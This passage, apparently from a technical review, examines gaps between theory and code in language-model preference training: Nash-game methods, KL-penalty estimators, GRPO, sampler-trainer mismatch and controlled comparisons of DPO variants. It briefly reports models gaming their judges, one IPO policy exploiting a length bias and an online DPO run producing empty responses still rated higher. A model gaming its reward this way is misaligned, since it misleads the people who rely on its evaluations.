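The targets are also much too large to reach in one round of training. With η = 1,000, a response that wins 60% of the time should become e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely in one round. A single pass of training presumably takes a few steps in that direction, which makes SPPO closer to an ordinary policy gradient method, a connection Wu and colleagues draw themselves.

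SPPO's success also doesn't seem to depend on accurate win rates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating a win rate to within 0.1 would take more than 100 yes-or-no comparisons per response. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticizes SPPO's margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them for the similarity of the two responses. But when Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from two samples instead of five, the final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.3% instead of 28.5%.

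SPPO's AlpacaEval score is good for a model that started at 17.1%. Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO runs peaked at 24.2%, and a public model trained the same way reached 26.4%. But AlpacaEval uses a different judge from the one that defined the game. Under the game's judge, the third-round policy trained with IPO came out ahead of SPPO's. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited this judge's bias toward long responses. If so, a Nash policy for that judge would also have to exploit the bias, at least well enough not to lose to the IPO policy. SPPO's better benchmark score may therefore partly reflect its failure to reach the equilibrium.

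### Two other gaps between proof and program

Rosset and colleagues proposed a theoretical and a practical version of their method in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024). Tsai, Nanda and colleagues re-implemented the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) and listed where it departs from the theoretical one. The theoretical version fits the policy to differences in win rate and returns a mixture of policies, while the practical version runs iterative DPO on selected pairs and returns the last policy.

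In the theoretical loss, the target for a pair is σ of the difference in win rates. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, but the DPO loss treats it as 1. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large margin. In the re-implementation, the margin is a difference of points on a scale from 0 to 6, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well it approximates a difference in win rates. Scoring each response with a single number also rules out cycles among the responses, so this step removes the cyclic preferences that motivated the game.

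Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the responses. In their ablation runs, the full method raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 43.9%. Leaving GPT-4o's own answers out of the candidates reduced the result to 37.0%. In a matched pair of runs, removing the replay of comparisons from earlier rounds reduced the win rate from 44.9% to 35.0%. The theoretical algorithm includes neither GPT-4o's answers nor the replay. Each result comes from a single run, GPT-4o was also the final judge, and none of the runs tested the mixture or cyclic preferences.

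Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does have a guarantee for the last policy. It adds a KL penalty for each player, so that the solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

a tilted distribution whose reward is the win rate against itself. The pull toward the reference policy damps the cycling. But each round requires samples from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, rescaled over all possible responses. According to Wu and colleagues, the implementation approximates this one token at a time. As with guidance in masked diffusion models, working token by token generally gives a different distribution, and Zhang and colleagues describe the guarantees for this approximation as unclear.

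### What the 2025 papers repair

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, argue that a useful guarantee has to cover the last policy, because storing and running every earlier model takes too much memory and compute. This is true for thousands of rounds, but with three or four, developers could try sampling from the mixture of all rounds' policies, which requires saving a few models and running only one per response.

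In each round, EGPO makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy, then returns to the current policy and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. Each player therefore responds to its opponent's likely next policy, which counteracts the cycling. In the game with a KL penalty, the last policy's distance from the solution shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − ηβ)^T.

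EGPO also avoids nested optimization. SPPO and similar algorithms define each new policy as the minimizer of a new loss, but in practice each minimization stops after a limited number of gradient steps, and the errors accumulate. Zhou and colleagues show that each EGPO update is equivalent to a gradient step on an online version of the IPO loss, which brings the implementation much closer to the algorithm in the proof. The proof still assumes a tabular policy, however, and noisy win rates leave an error of order σ²/(ηβ²), where σ² measures the noise. At β = 0.1, the factor 1/β² is 100.

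*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient version of EGPO requires sampling responses uniformly from all possible responses. For text, almost all of those would be gibberish. The paper's own analysis uses samples from the current policy and allows the policy to be a general function of its weights, as in real training.

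Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last policy of the simplest self-play gradient method converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. They then remove that condition by adding a second penalty for moving away from a recent policy. The proof still assumes that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from optimal, up to some approximation error. This assumption rules out the bad stationary points that make neural networks hard to analyze. They verify it for simple softmax policies and a broader class with well-behaved gradients, but not for transformers, which language models use. With noisy gradients, the basic method's guarantee also requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of updates. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the recent policy with a moving average of past weights.

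Zhang and colleagues aim instead for a faster rate. Their method, ONPO, uses the previous round's win rates as a forecast for the next, and they state a bound of 4√D/T for the mixture. The printed proof supports only about 4D/T when D is large, because it requires η to be at most ½ and contains the term D/η, which is then at least 2D. The rate is still 1/T, but the bound is tighter than the ordinary 4√(D/T) only once T exceeds D, or about 2,300 rounds for the long responses above.

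The experiments ran three or five rounds with η = 100 and kept the last policy, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may not converge. With a Mistral model, ONPO still reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.3% for the best competing method. They take this as support for the improved bound, but the bound doesn't apply to the policy they tested. ONPO also fits two models in succession to each round's comparisons, so its final policy has had one more update than a plain self-play run of the same length. That could account for some of the gain.

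### Online and offline training

All these methods are online, meaning that they collect comparisons of new responses during training, whereas offline methods use a fixed dataset. Online training usually does better in practice. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, the choice shouldn't matter for DPO, because the optimum is the same whichever policy supplied the responses.

Coverage is an obvious possible reason. In the earlier example where the data left out the third response, a model trained with DPO could give that response 99% of the time without raising the loss. Online training would soon sample that response and compare it with the others.

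But coverage doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage of online training. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the data was enough to explain it and pointed to on-policy sampling as the deciding factor. They also cite 2025 work by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which synchronizing the response-generating model with the trained policy only every few updates worked about as well as fully online training and much better than offline training. Fresh responses therefore seem to matter, but they don't have to come from exactly the current policy, even though some proofs require this.

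Some sources of comparisons may also make optimization faster. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compare samplers for tabular policies with exact gradients. When both responses are drawn uniformly, the error in the implicit reward differences after T updates is at most 0.588^T. When half of the sampling is replaced with pairs in which one response is more likely to have a high implicit reward and the other a low one, the bound becomes 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five updates, the first bound is about 0.07 and the second about 0.0000002.

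The logistic function flattens out for large reward differences, so pairs with a large difference contribute too little to the gradient. The new sampler compensates by drawing those pairs more often. A practical version beat ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a safety dataset.

However, this result doesn't explain the usual advantage of online training. Shi and colleagues map both ordinary offline DPO and on-policy DPO onto the slower, uniform sampler in their theory, and the faster sampler requires choosing pairs deliberately.

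Published comparisons of online and offline training are hard to interpret because the two often use different labels. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, one round of Direct Nash Optimization reached 39.0%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO, but the online run had GPT-4o's ratings and answers, while the offline run used an older dataset. They didn't run offline DPO on the first round's pairs. Doing so would have shown whether new responses in later rounds add anything. Their online DPO baseline, which they barely tuned, finished at 29.9%, below the model it started from.

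Online training also doesn't correct a bad judge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2B with online DPO against the reward model Beaver-7B. In one run, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, with all 16 test responses empty by step 500. The judge still rated the trained model above the original more than 70% of the time.

### Choosing which comparisons to make

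A good response that the current policy rarely gives can take a long time to find by sampling. Theorists address this with optimism, which means favoring responses whose quality is uncertain. Comparing such a response with another either reveals that it is good or reduces the uncertainty about it. In 2024, for example, Xie and colleagues added an optimistic term to the DPO loss and proved a bound on the number of comparisons needed. Shi and colleagues note that such proofs tend to assume an oracle that finds the exact maximum-likelihood policy after each batch of data, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee.

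Active selection has a similar purpose. It generates many candidate pairs and requests labels only for those that seem most informative. In April 2026, Oh et al. compared one such method with random selection. The method picks the prompts where the model's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Both selectors used the same prompts and labeling budget, and each ran for 625 training steps.

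The tests covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and each setting had three random seeds. Oh and colleagues measured each trained model's win rate against its pre-DPO version, using the same judge as in training, and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

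Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions.

| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of labeling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

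Active selection looked better in some settings where training was unstable. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness and the weakest judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs. But with the same judge and Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, accuracy fell by 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection. The standard deviation for active selection was 18.9 points, roughly what would result if one of three runs collapsed and the other two were fine. Three seeds are too few to show which selector makes collapse less likely.

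The study is good evidence against this selection rule for small models, but weaker evidence against the theory of exploration, because the rule isn't optimistic. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy already assigns one response a much higher reward than the other, whereas an optimistic method would look for responses whose quality is still uncertain given the data. Oh and colleagues tested only this active method and none of the algorithms with sample-efficiency proofs.

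## Does the code optimize the objective the paper states?

The code often does not optimize the stated objective. The gaps described so far are visible in the papers themselves, but training code can also depart from an algorithm that a paper states correctly. Two teams can both report maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence, yet run code that updates the model in different directions. Such differences have sometimes determined whether training succeeded or collapsed.

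### Four ways to code one KL penalty

The exact KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy is a sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from the responses that the policy generates. For each token, it computes u = π_ref/π, the reference policy's probability for that token divided by the policy's own. Two estimates are common:

K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

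The K1 and K3 estimators both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own tokens, because u, the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, averages to 1. Developers often prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less from sample to sample.

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate K with the right average need not have a gradient with the right average. A change in the weights alters the value of K for each token, and it also alters how often the policy produces that token. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

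E[∇K] + E[K·∇log π].

Adding K to the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation cannot differentiate through random sampling. Subtracting K from the reward gives only the second, because the reinforcement learning algorithm treats K as a fixed number.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the four combinations. A single token with two possible values is enough to show how they differ. Let the policy give the first value probability σ(θ) with θ = 0, which is 0.5, and let the reference policy give it 0.8. For the first value, K1 is −0.470 and K3 is 0.130. For the second, they are 0.916 and 0.316. Both estimates average 0.223, the true KL divergence. Raising θ increases the log-probability of the first value at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of the second at the same rate. K1 in the reward therefore gives

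½·(−0.470)·(0.5) + ½·(0.916)·(−0.5) = −0.347,

which is the true gradient. A negative gradient means that raising θ, and so moving toward the reference policy, reduces the penalty.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.347 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the loss | −0.300 | Stable |
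| K3 in the reward | −0.047 | Collapse |

With K1 in the loss, each sample contributes either 0.5 or −0.5 to the penalty's gradient, and these contributions cancel on average. The penalty therefore adds noise proportional to β but does not keep the policy near the reference.

K3 in the reward is worse than the table suggests, because its gradient can have the wrong sign. If the policy gives the first value a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, K3 is 4.9 for that value, which the reference policy favors, and 0.7 for the other. The algorithm therefore puts the larger penalty on the value it should encourage, and the average gradient of +0.38 pushes that value's probability even lower. At 0.9, the average gradient is −0.03, which pushes the probability up, again away from the reference policy's 0.8.

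Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with β between 0.05 and 1. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer. With K3 in the reward, every run collapsed completely or partly. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, although the paper describes its run at β = 0.1 as stable in the text and unstable in a figure caption.

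### Why a biased penalty can train well

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses K3 in the loss. This loss term has a biased gradient, yet training was stable. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because, for each token, the gradient equals that of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the two policies. In the example, the forward gradient is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. It always pushes the policy toward the reference, and it is strong where the policy has almost stopped producing something the reference favors. When the policy's probability is 0.1, the forward gradient is −0.70, compared with −0.32 for the intended penalty.

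So the code does optimize a sensible objective, at least for single-token responses, but one with a different solution. Maximizing average reward minus β·KL(π_ref‖π) gives

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example with β = 1, this policy is (0.27, 0.25, 0.48), while the tilted distribution is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). It scores 0.72 on the stated objective J, compared with the optimum of 0.77. The loss of J is small, but theorems about the tilted distribution don't describe this policy.

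Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward led to better models than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement averaged 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions, which were not part of training. For Llama, it averaged 15.9% and 3.7%. They attribute the improvement to the unbiased gradient, but part of it could come from weaker regularization. Accuracy rose as β fell, and K3 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference by the forward measure, so K3 might have performed as well at a β below 0.05, the smallest they tried in these runs. In a further test on code reasoning, training with no KL penalty worked best.

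For longer responses, putting the penalty in the loss also omits each token's effect on later ones. Suppose that the policy and the reference agree on the first token, choosing *a* or *b* with equal probability. After *a*, their distributions over the second token have a KL divergence of 1, and after *b* they agree. Raising the probability of *a* therefore raises the total KL divergence, at a rate of 0.25 per unit of θ. But K3 in the loss gives zero gradient for the first token, because the two policies assign it the same probability.

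Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive this missing term and add it back by penalizing each token for the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. They apply this penalty after GRPO has processed the rewards, for a reason that complicates the advice to use K1 in the reward.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that when answers are either right or wrong, this division changes the objective from the success rate p to 2·arcsin(√p), a result they credit in part to earlier work. GRPO therefore doesn't maximize average reward, even without an added penalty. The slope of the new objective is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets about five times the weight of one it solves half the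 time.

If the KL penalty is already part of the reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales it too. When every answer in a group is correct, the responses differ only in their penalties, so the division cancels β. A tiny β then has the same effect as a large one, apart from the effect of a small constant that code usually adds to avoid dividing by zero. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed when the penalty was in the reward. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, so their recommendation does not carry over to standard GRPO.

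Some recipes drop the KL penalty. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library includes a KL weight of zero in the settings for reproducing one GRPO variant. The objective then has no reference policy, and the optimal policy always gives a response with the highest reward.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

All these calculations assume that the responses come from the policy being trained. Large training runs usually use two programs, an inference engine that generates responses quickly and a trainer that computes gradients. If the two assign different probabilities to the same token, the data are off-policy even though they appear to be on-policy.

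One cause is that computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the engine's most likely next token was "that", while the trainer's, with identical weights, was a colon and a line break. Most differences are far smaller, but they can be larger in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a rounding error can change which ones.

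The other cause is stale weights. To save time, many systems let the engine keep generating with an old copy of the weights while the trainer updates its own.

Suppose a token has two possible values that lead to equally good responses, each with an advantage (reward minus the average) of 1. If the trainer and the engine both give the first value a probability of 0.5, the policy gradient averages zero, which is correct because neither value is better. If the engine instead samples the first value 60% of the time while the trainer's probability is still 0.5, the average becomes 0.6·0.5 − 0.4·0.5 = 0.1, and the update moves the trainer's probability toward the engine's. If the advantage is −1, the update moves the trainer's probability away from the engine's, which widens the mismatch.

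Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's. Score centering instead subtracts the average gradient direction of the engine's samples. Both methods remove the spurious 0.1, but neither fully corrects a long response, because earlier tokens also came from the wrong distribution. The exact weight would be the product of the ratios for all the tokens, which can be enormous. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports that the trainer's and engine's total log-probabilities for long responses differed by 8.9, or a factor of about 7,000, when the engine stored its weights in a low-precision 8-bit format. Developers therefore usually correct one token at a time and cap the ratio.

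### Corrections under each kind of mismatch

In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues tested corrections on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. One engine had current weights but used the 8-bit format. Another used the more precise 16-bit format but was due to receive new weights only every 64 steps. The runs lasted 40 steps, so this engine generated everything with the initial model unless a method updated it sooner.

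The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three runs. "Deviation" is the KL divergence from a model trained on-policy, divided by the divergence between two independent on-policy runs, so a value near 1 is as good as one can expect.

| Correction | 8-bit: deviation | 8-bit: accuracy | Stale: deviation | Stale: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
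| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | – | 1.9 | 31.7% |

The initial model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles, and on-policy training raised this to 46.5%. Score centering fully made up for the error from 8-bit arithmetic but did badly with stale weights. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two errors develop. The numerical error stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token throughout training. The error from stale weights grew, because each update moved the trainer further from the engine, and the bias left after correction fed into the next update.

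Importance sampling interrupts this loop only while the ratios stay moderate. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, a few tokens dominated the weighted average by step 11, and the method then failed. Final accuracy was 0.5%, down from the initial model's 33.4%.

The paper's own method, discrepancy-lag correction, handles numerical error and staleness separately. It measures how much each contributes to a token's error by running an extra pass through the trainer with the engine's weights. It then centers the numerical part, clips the ratio for the stale part, and copies fresh weights to the engine when too few tokens dominate the average. On Qwen3-1.7B it reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training.

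The fresh weights seem to have mattered more than the formula. Without them, two of the three runs on the larger model (1.7B) fell below their initial accuracy. In those runs, the KL divergence measured on the engine's own text still looked normal, so a developer watching it would have had no warning. On the smaller model, the new method did no better than importance sampling with centering, and Li and colleagues did not run that comparison on the larger model.

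The experiment used small models, short runs and only 64 test puzzles. Its stale condition was severe, since some of the engines never received an update. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of mismatch need different corrections. They give little indication of how large the damage would be in an ordinary training run, where the numerical error may take much longer to do harm.

### How much the mismatch matters in longer runs

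Zhong and colleagues answered that question for numerical error by building an engine that uses the trainer's code for each operation and a fixed order of addition, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B with plain policy gradients, taking one update per batch so that stale weights could not affect the results. With the standard engine, vLLM, the training reward peaked at 0.57 and fell to 0.26 after step 280. With the matching engine, it reached 0.75. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the final score was 0.07 with vLLM and 0.53 with the matching engine.

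Numerical error can therefore wreck a run even without stale data, including in a dense model, which has no subnetworks to switch between. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO and the matching engine, held a reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the reward fell to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. A 40-step experiment would have missed this. The usual KL estimates stayed almost flat during the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

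GRPO code can take the old probabilities in its ratio from either the trainer or the engine. That run used the trainer's. Using the engine's avoided the complete collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The engine's probabilities describe the sampling correctly, but the gradient still comes from the trainer, and an update that helps in the trainer may not help in the engine. Zhong and colleagues found that early in training, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when the two programs matched. Capping token ratios and discarding responses with a large total mismatch brought performance close to that of the matching engine.

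In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found milder effects. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, with three runs for each method. Average accuracy without correction was 31.0%, 35.8% and 68.3%, all higher than before training. The best correction raised these to 34.8%, 37.2% and 69.9%. GSM8K answers are short, whereas Zhong and colleagues' large model could write up to 20,480 tokens per response. This may explain why none of the uncorrected runs collapsed.

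The best correction was Yu and colleagues' own, and it rests on a simple identity. If the trainer gives a token probability p, and the two programs' log-odds for it differ by ε, the importance ratio is

p + (1 − p)·e^ε.

At ε = 1, this ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.55 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap of 2 would cut only the second, although the programs disagree equally about both tokens. The paper's method uses a tighter cap for tokens with higher probability.

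A bad correction did far more damage than no correction. On the smallest model, capping the ratio at a fixed 1.13 affected about 4% of tokens, roughly as many as the best method did, but lowered average accuracy from 28.9% before training to 8.9%. Raising very small ratios as well as capping large ones lowered it to 6.0%. Using the exact ratio, which is unbiased for each token, gave 32.5% on that model but was slightly worse than no correction on another. A few very large ratios make its average unreliable, so an unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee good training here.

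Another approach is to choose an objective that allows for old data. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses the engine's policy as the reference in the KL-regularized objective. The log-ratio of the ideal policy to the engine's is then (r − V)/β, where V is the soft value of the prompt. The paper's method, OAPL, fits the policy to this equation by least squares. The ideal policy minimizes this loss whichever policy generated the responses, so OAPL doesn't need an importance ratio to correct for old data. OAPL beat GRPO with importance sampling on three mathematics competitions. In coding, it matched a public model trained with a version of GRPO while generating about a third as many responses, even though the engine could lag by up to 400 updates.

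OAPL also has gaps between theorem and code. It estimates V from a small group of responses, so a group with no correct answer gives an estimate of 0, even though the true V is 0.54 when the success rate is 1% and β = 0.1. The reference policy also changes each time the engine receives new weights. Ten exact rounds would give the tilted distribution for β/10 relative to the original model, so the β in the loss doesn't determine how far the final policy can move.

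### PPO and the IPO loss

Before the current wave of language-model training, researchers knew that code could matter more than the stated algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RLHF, limits each update by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), explicitly limits the KL divergence. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) examined "code-level optimizations", additions that appear only in implementations or that papers mention as minor details. These additions accounted for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO and changed how both algorithms behaved.

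The clip also constrains the policy less than intended. Ritter and colleagues point out that the ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping does not limit the first gradient step. If that step is too large, clipping cannot bring the policy back.

The name "PPO" does not specify which policy goes in the denominator of the ratio. Li and colleagues' PPO runs failed completely with stale weights, although Marek and Ryabinin had earlier found that PPO trained well with them. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the denominator. They used the trainer's policy just before each batch, so the ratio did not include the lag between trainer and engine, and the clip could not limit it. With the engine's weights in the denominator, the clip acts on the lag directly.

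The IPO loss has a similar history in TRL. The library added it in the release *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements*. Argilla's series of explanatory posts, *RLHF and alternatives*, then warned readers that "due to a discrepancy" they had to use TRL's development version. In the notes for a later release, *DPO important fixes*, the developers announced that they had fixed issues with the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results". Anyone who compared IPO with DPO using the earlier code may not have tested the published loss.

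Whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens can change this loss drastically. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn et al., 2024) notes that direct alignment losses use the log-likelihood of a whole response, which depends on its length, while ordinary supervised training averages over tokens. The derivations of DPO and IPO call for the sum, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

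At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the change in the log-ratio between two responses is 5. If both responses have 200 tokens and the code averages token log-probabilities instead of summing them, the summed log-ratio has to change by 1,000 to meet that target, as if β were 0.0005. When the lengths differ, no adjustment of β makes the two versions equivalent, because averaging replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A long response and a short one can then count as equally likely even if the long one is 10⁵⁰ times less probable. Averaging may still train a better model, since it removes the loss's dependence on length, but the guarantee that IPO has a finite optimum close to the reference policy was proved for the sum.

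## Do methods with better theory win controlled comparisons?

Methods with stronger theory do not reliably beat plain DPO in controlled comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because most of the comparisons can't detect a difference of a few points, some use settings that favor one method, and hardly any measure the flaw that a method was meant to fix.

### The OXRL study

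*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports results from about 240 training runs in OXRL, a framework in which all methods share a data pipeline, optimizer and evaluation code. To add a method, a researcher supplies only its loss function. All runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models and used training problems from GSM8K, with preference pairs made from the models' own answers.

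The main comparison covers eight methods at up to four model sizes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates reference solutions. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces it to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the loss

−log σ(β·(a_w − a_l) − γ),

where a is a response's average log-probability per token and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are versions of GRPO that generate new answers during training. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

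| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% | – | – |

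SimPO is the worst offline method at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the training method also differed. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, while the smaller models had all their weights trained. LoRA is probably not the cause, because the two approaches gave similar results at 3B, but nobody ran full training at 7B.

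A second experiment compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5B, using five runs of each. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the variants ranged from 53.9% for ORPO to 38.2% for SimPO. With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm even if all the methods were equal. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by 19, lowering it to about 0.26%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it was 11.5 points worse.

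The ranking shows no clear connection with theory. ORPO adds an odds-based preference term to ordinary supervised training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) that its score does not come from the RLHF objective in the way DPO's does. ORPO still came first. SPPO came third and IPO fourth. According to Liu, Fang and colleagues in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), EXO rests on an argument that DPO's approximation of the optimal policy is biased. EXO came fifteenth, three places below DPO. The ranking leaves out χPO, PEPO and AuxDPO, so it doesn't test some of the most explicit guarantees.

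### A missed threshold is not a tie

ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's (p = 0.013). The average for DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep preferred responses likely, was 3.9 points above DPO's (p = 0.019). Neither result passes the corrected threshold, so the data don't rule out a difference of zero. Li dismisses such gains as noise, but the data don't show that the methods are equivalent. With the same correction, the confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about −2 to +10 points. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval to fit inside some small range, such as one point either side of zero.

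Li writes that five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. That can't be right, since ORPO's difference of 2.5 standard deviations missed the significance threshold. At the corrected threshold, five runs give an 80% chance only if the true difference is about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points given DPO's variation between runs. The same chance of detecting a one-point difference would take about 150 runs of each method.

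Comparing each variant only with DPO also wastes information, because DPO ranks near the middle. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest-ranked methods, the averages of the other 18 have a variance of 5.8, whereas the reported variation between runs would produce only about 1.1. An analysis of variance, which tests whether all 18 could be equal, gives F ≈ 5, far more than chance would explain. The study's figures therefore suggest that the loss functions differ, but can't establish which ones beat DPO.

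This is hard to reconcile with the paper's "hierarchy of leverage", which attributes about 50 points to model size, 10 to the training paradigm, 9 to online training and only 1 to the loss function. The 1-point figure seems to come from early runs in which DPO, IPO and KTO finished within 0.7 points of each other at 0.5B and 1.2 points at 1.5B. In later runs at 1.5B they were 3.2 points apart, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. At 7B, the four preference losses span 5.6 points. The 20 methods in the second experiment span 15.7 points.

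### Seeds, answer formats and settings

The later runs were necessary because OXRL did not pass the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, to the component that shuffles the data. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the data in the same order and produced identical models. After fixing this bug, Li repeated five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so SimPO's lead over DPO there, 26 of 1,319 test problems, comes from effectively one run of each method.

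The bug also casts doubt on the p-values. In the experiment with 20 methods, 12 methods each ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, yet every method's accuracy varied between runs. The models always picked the most probable token, so identical models should give nearly identical answers. Every significance test depends on this variation, and its source is unclear.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the strangest results. The main scores count an answer only if it appears in a prescribed format. The 3B starting model scores 10.7% under this strict rule and 62.9% under a more flexible one. In the original run, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, so training seems to have improved the format while making the answers worse.

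At 7B, SimPO scores 81.0% under the flexible rule, behind DPO (85.0%), IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). Some SimPO responses must pass the strict rule and fail the flexible one, presumably because the flexible rule extracts a different number from the text. Neither rule is therefore a clean measure of mathematical ability. If we take each method's higher score, SimPO is still first, but it leads DPO by only 0.8 points.

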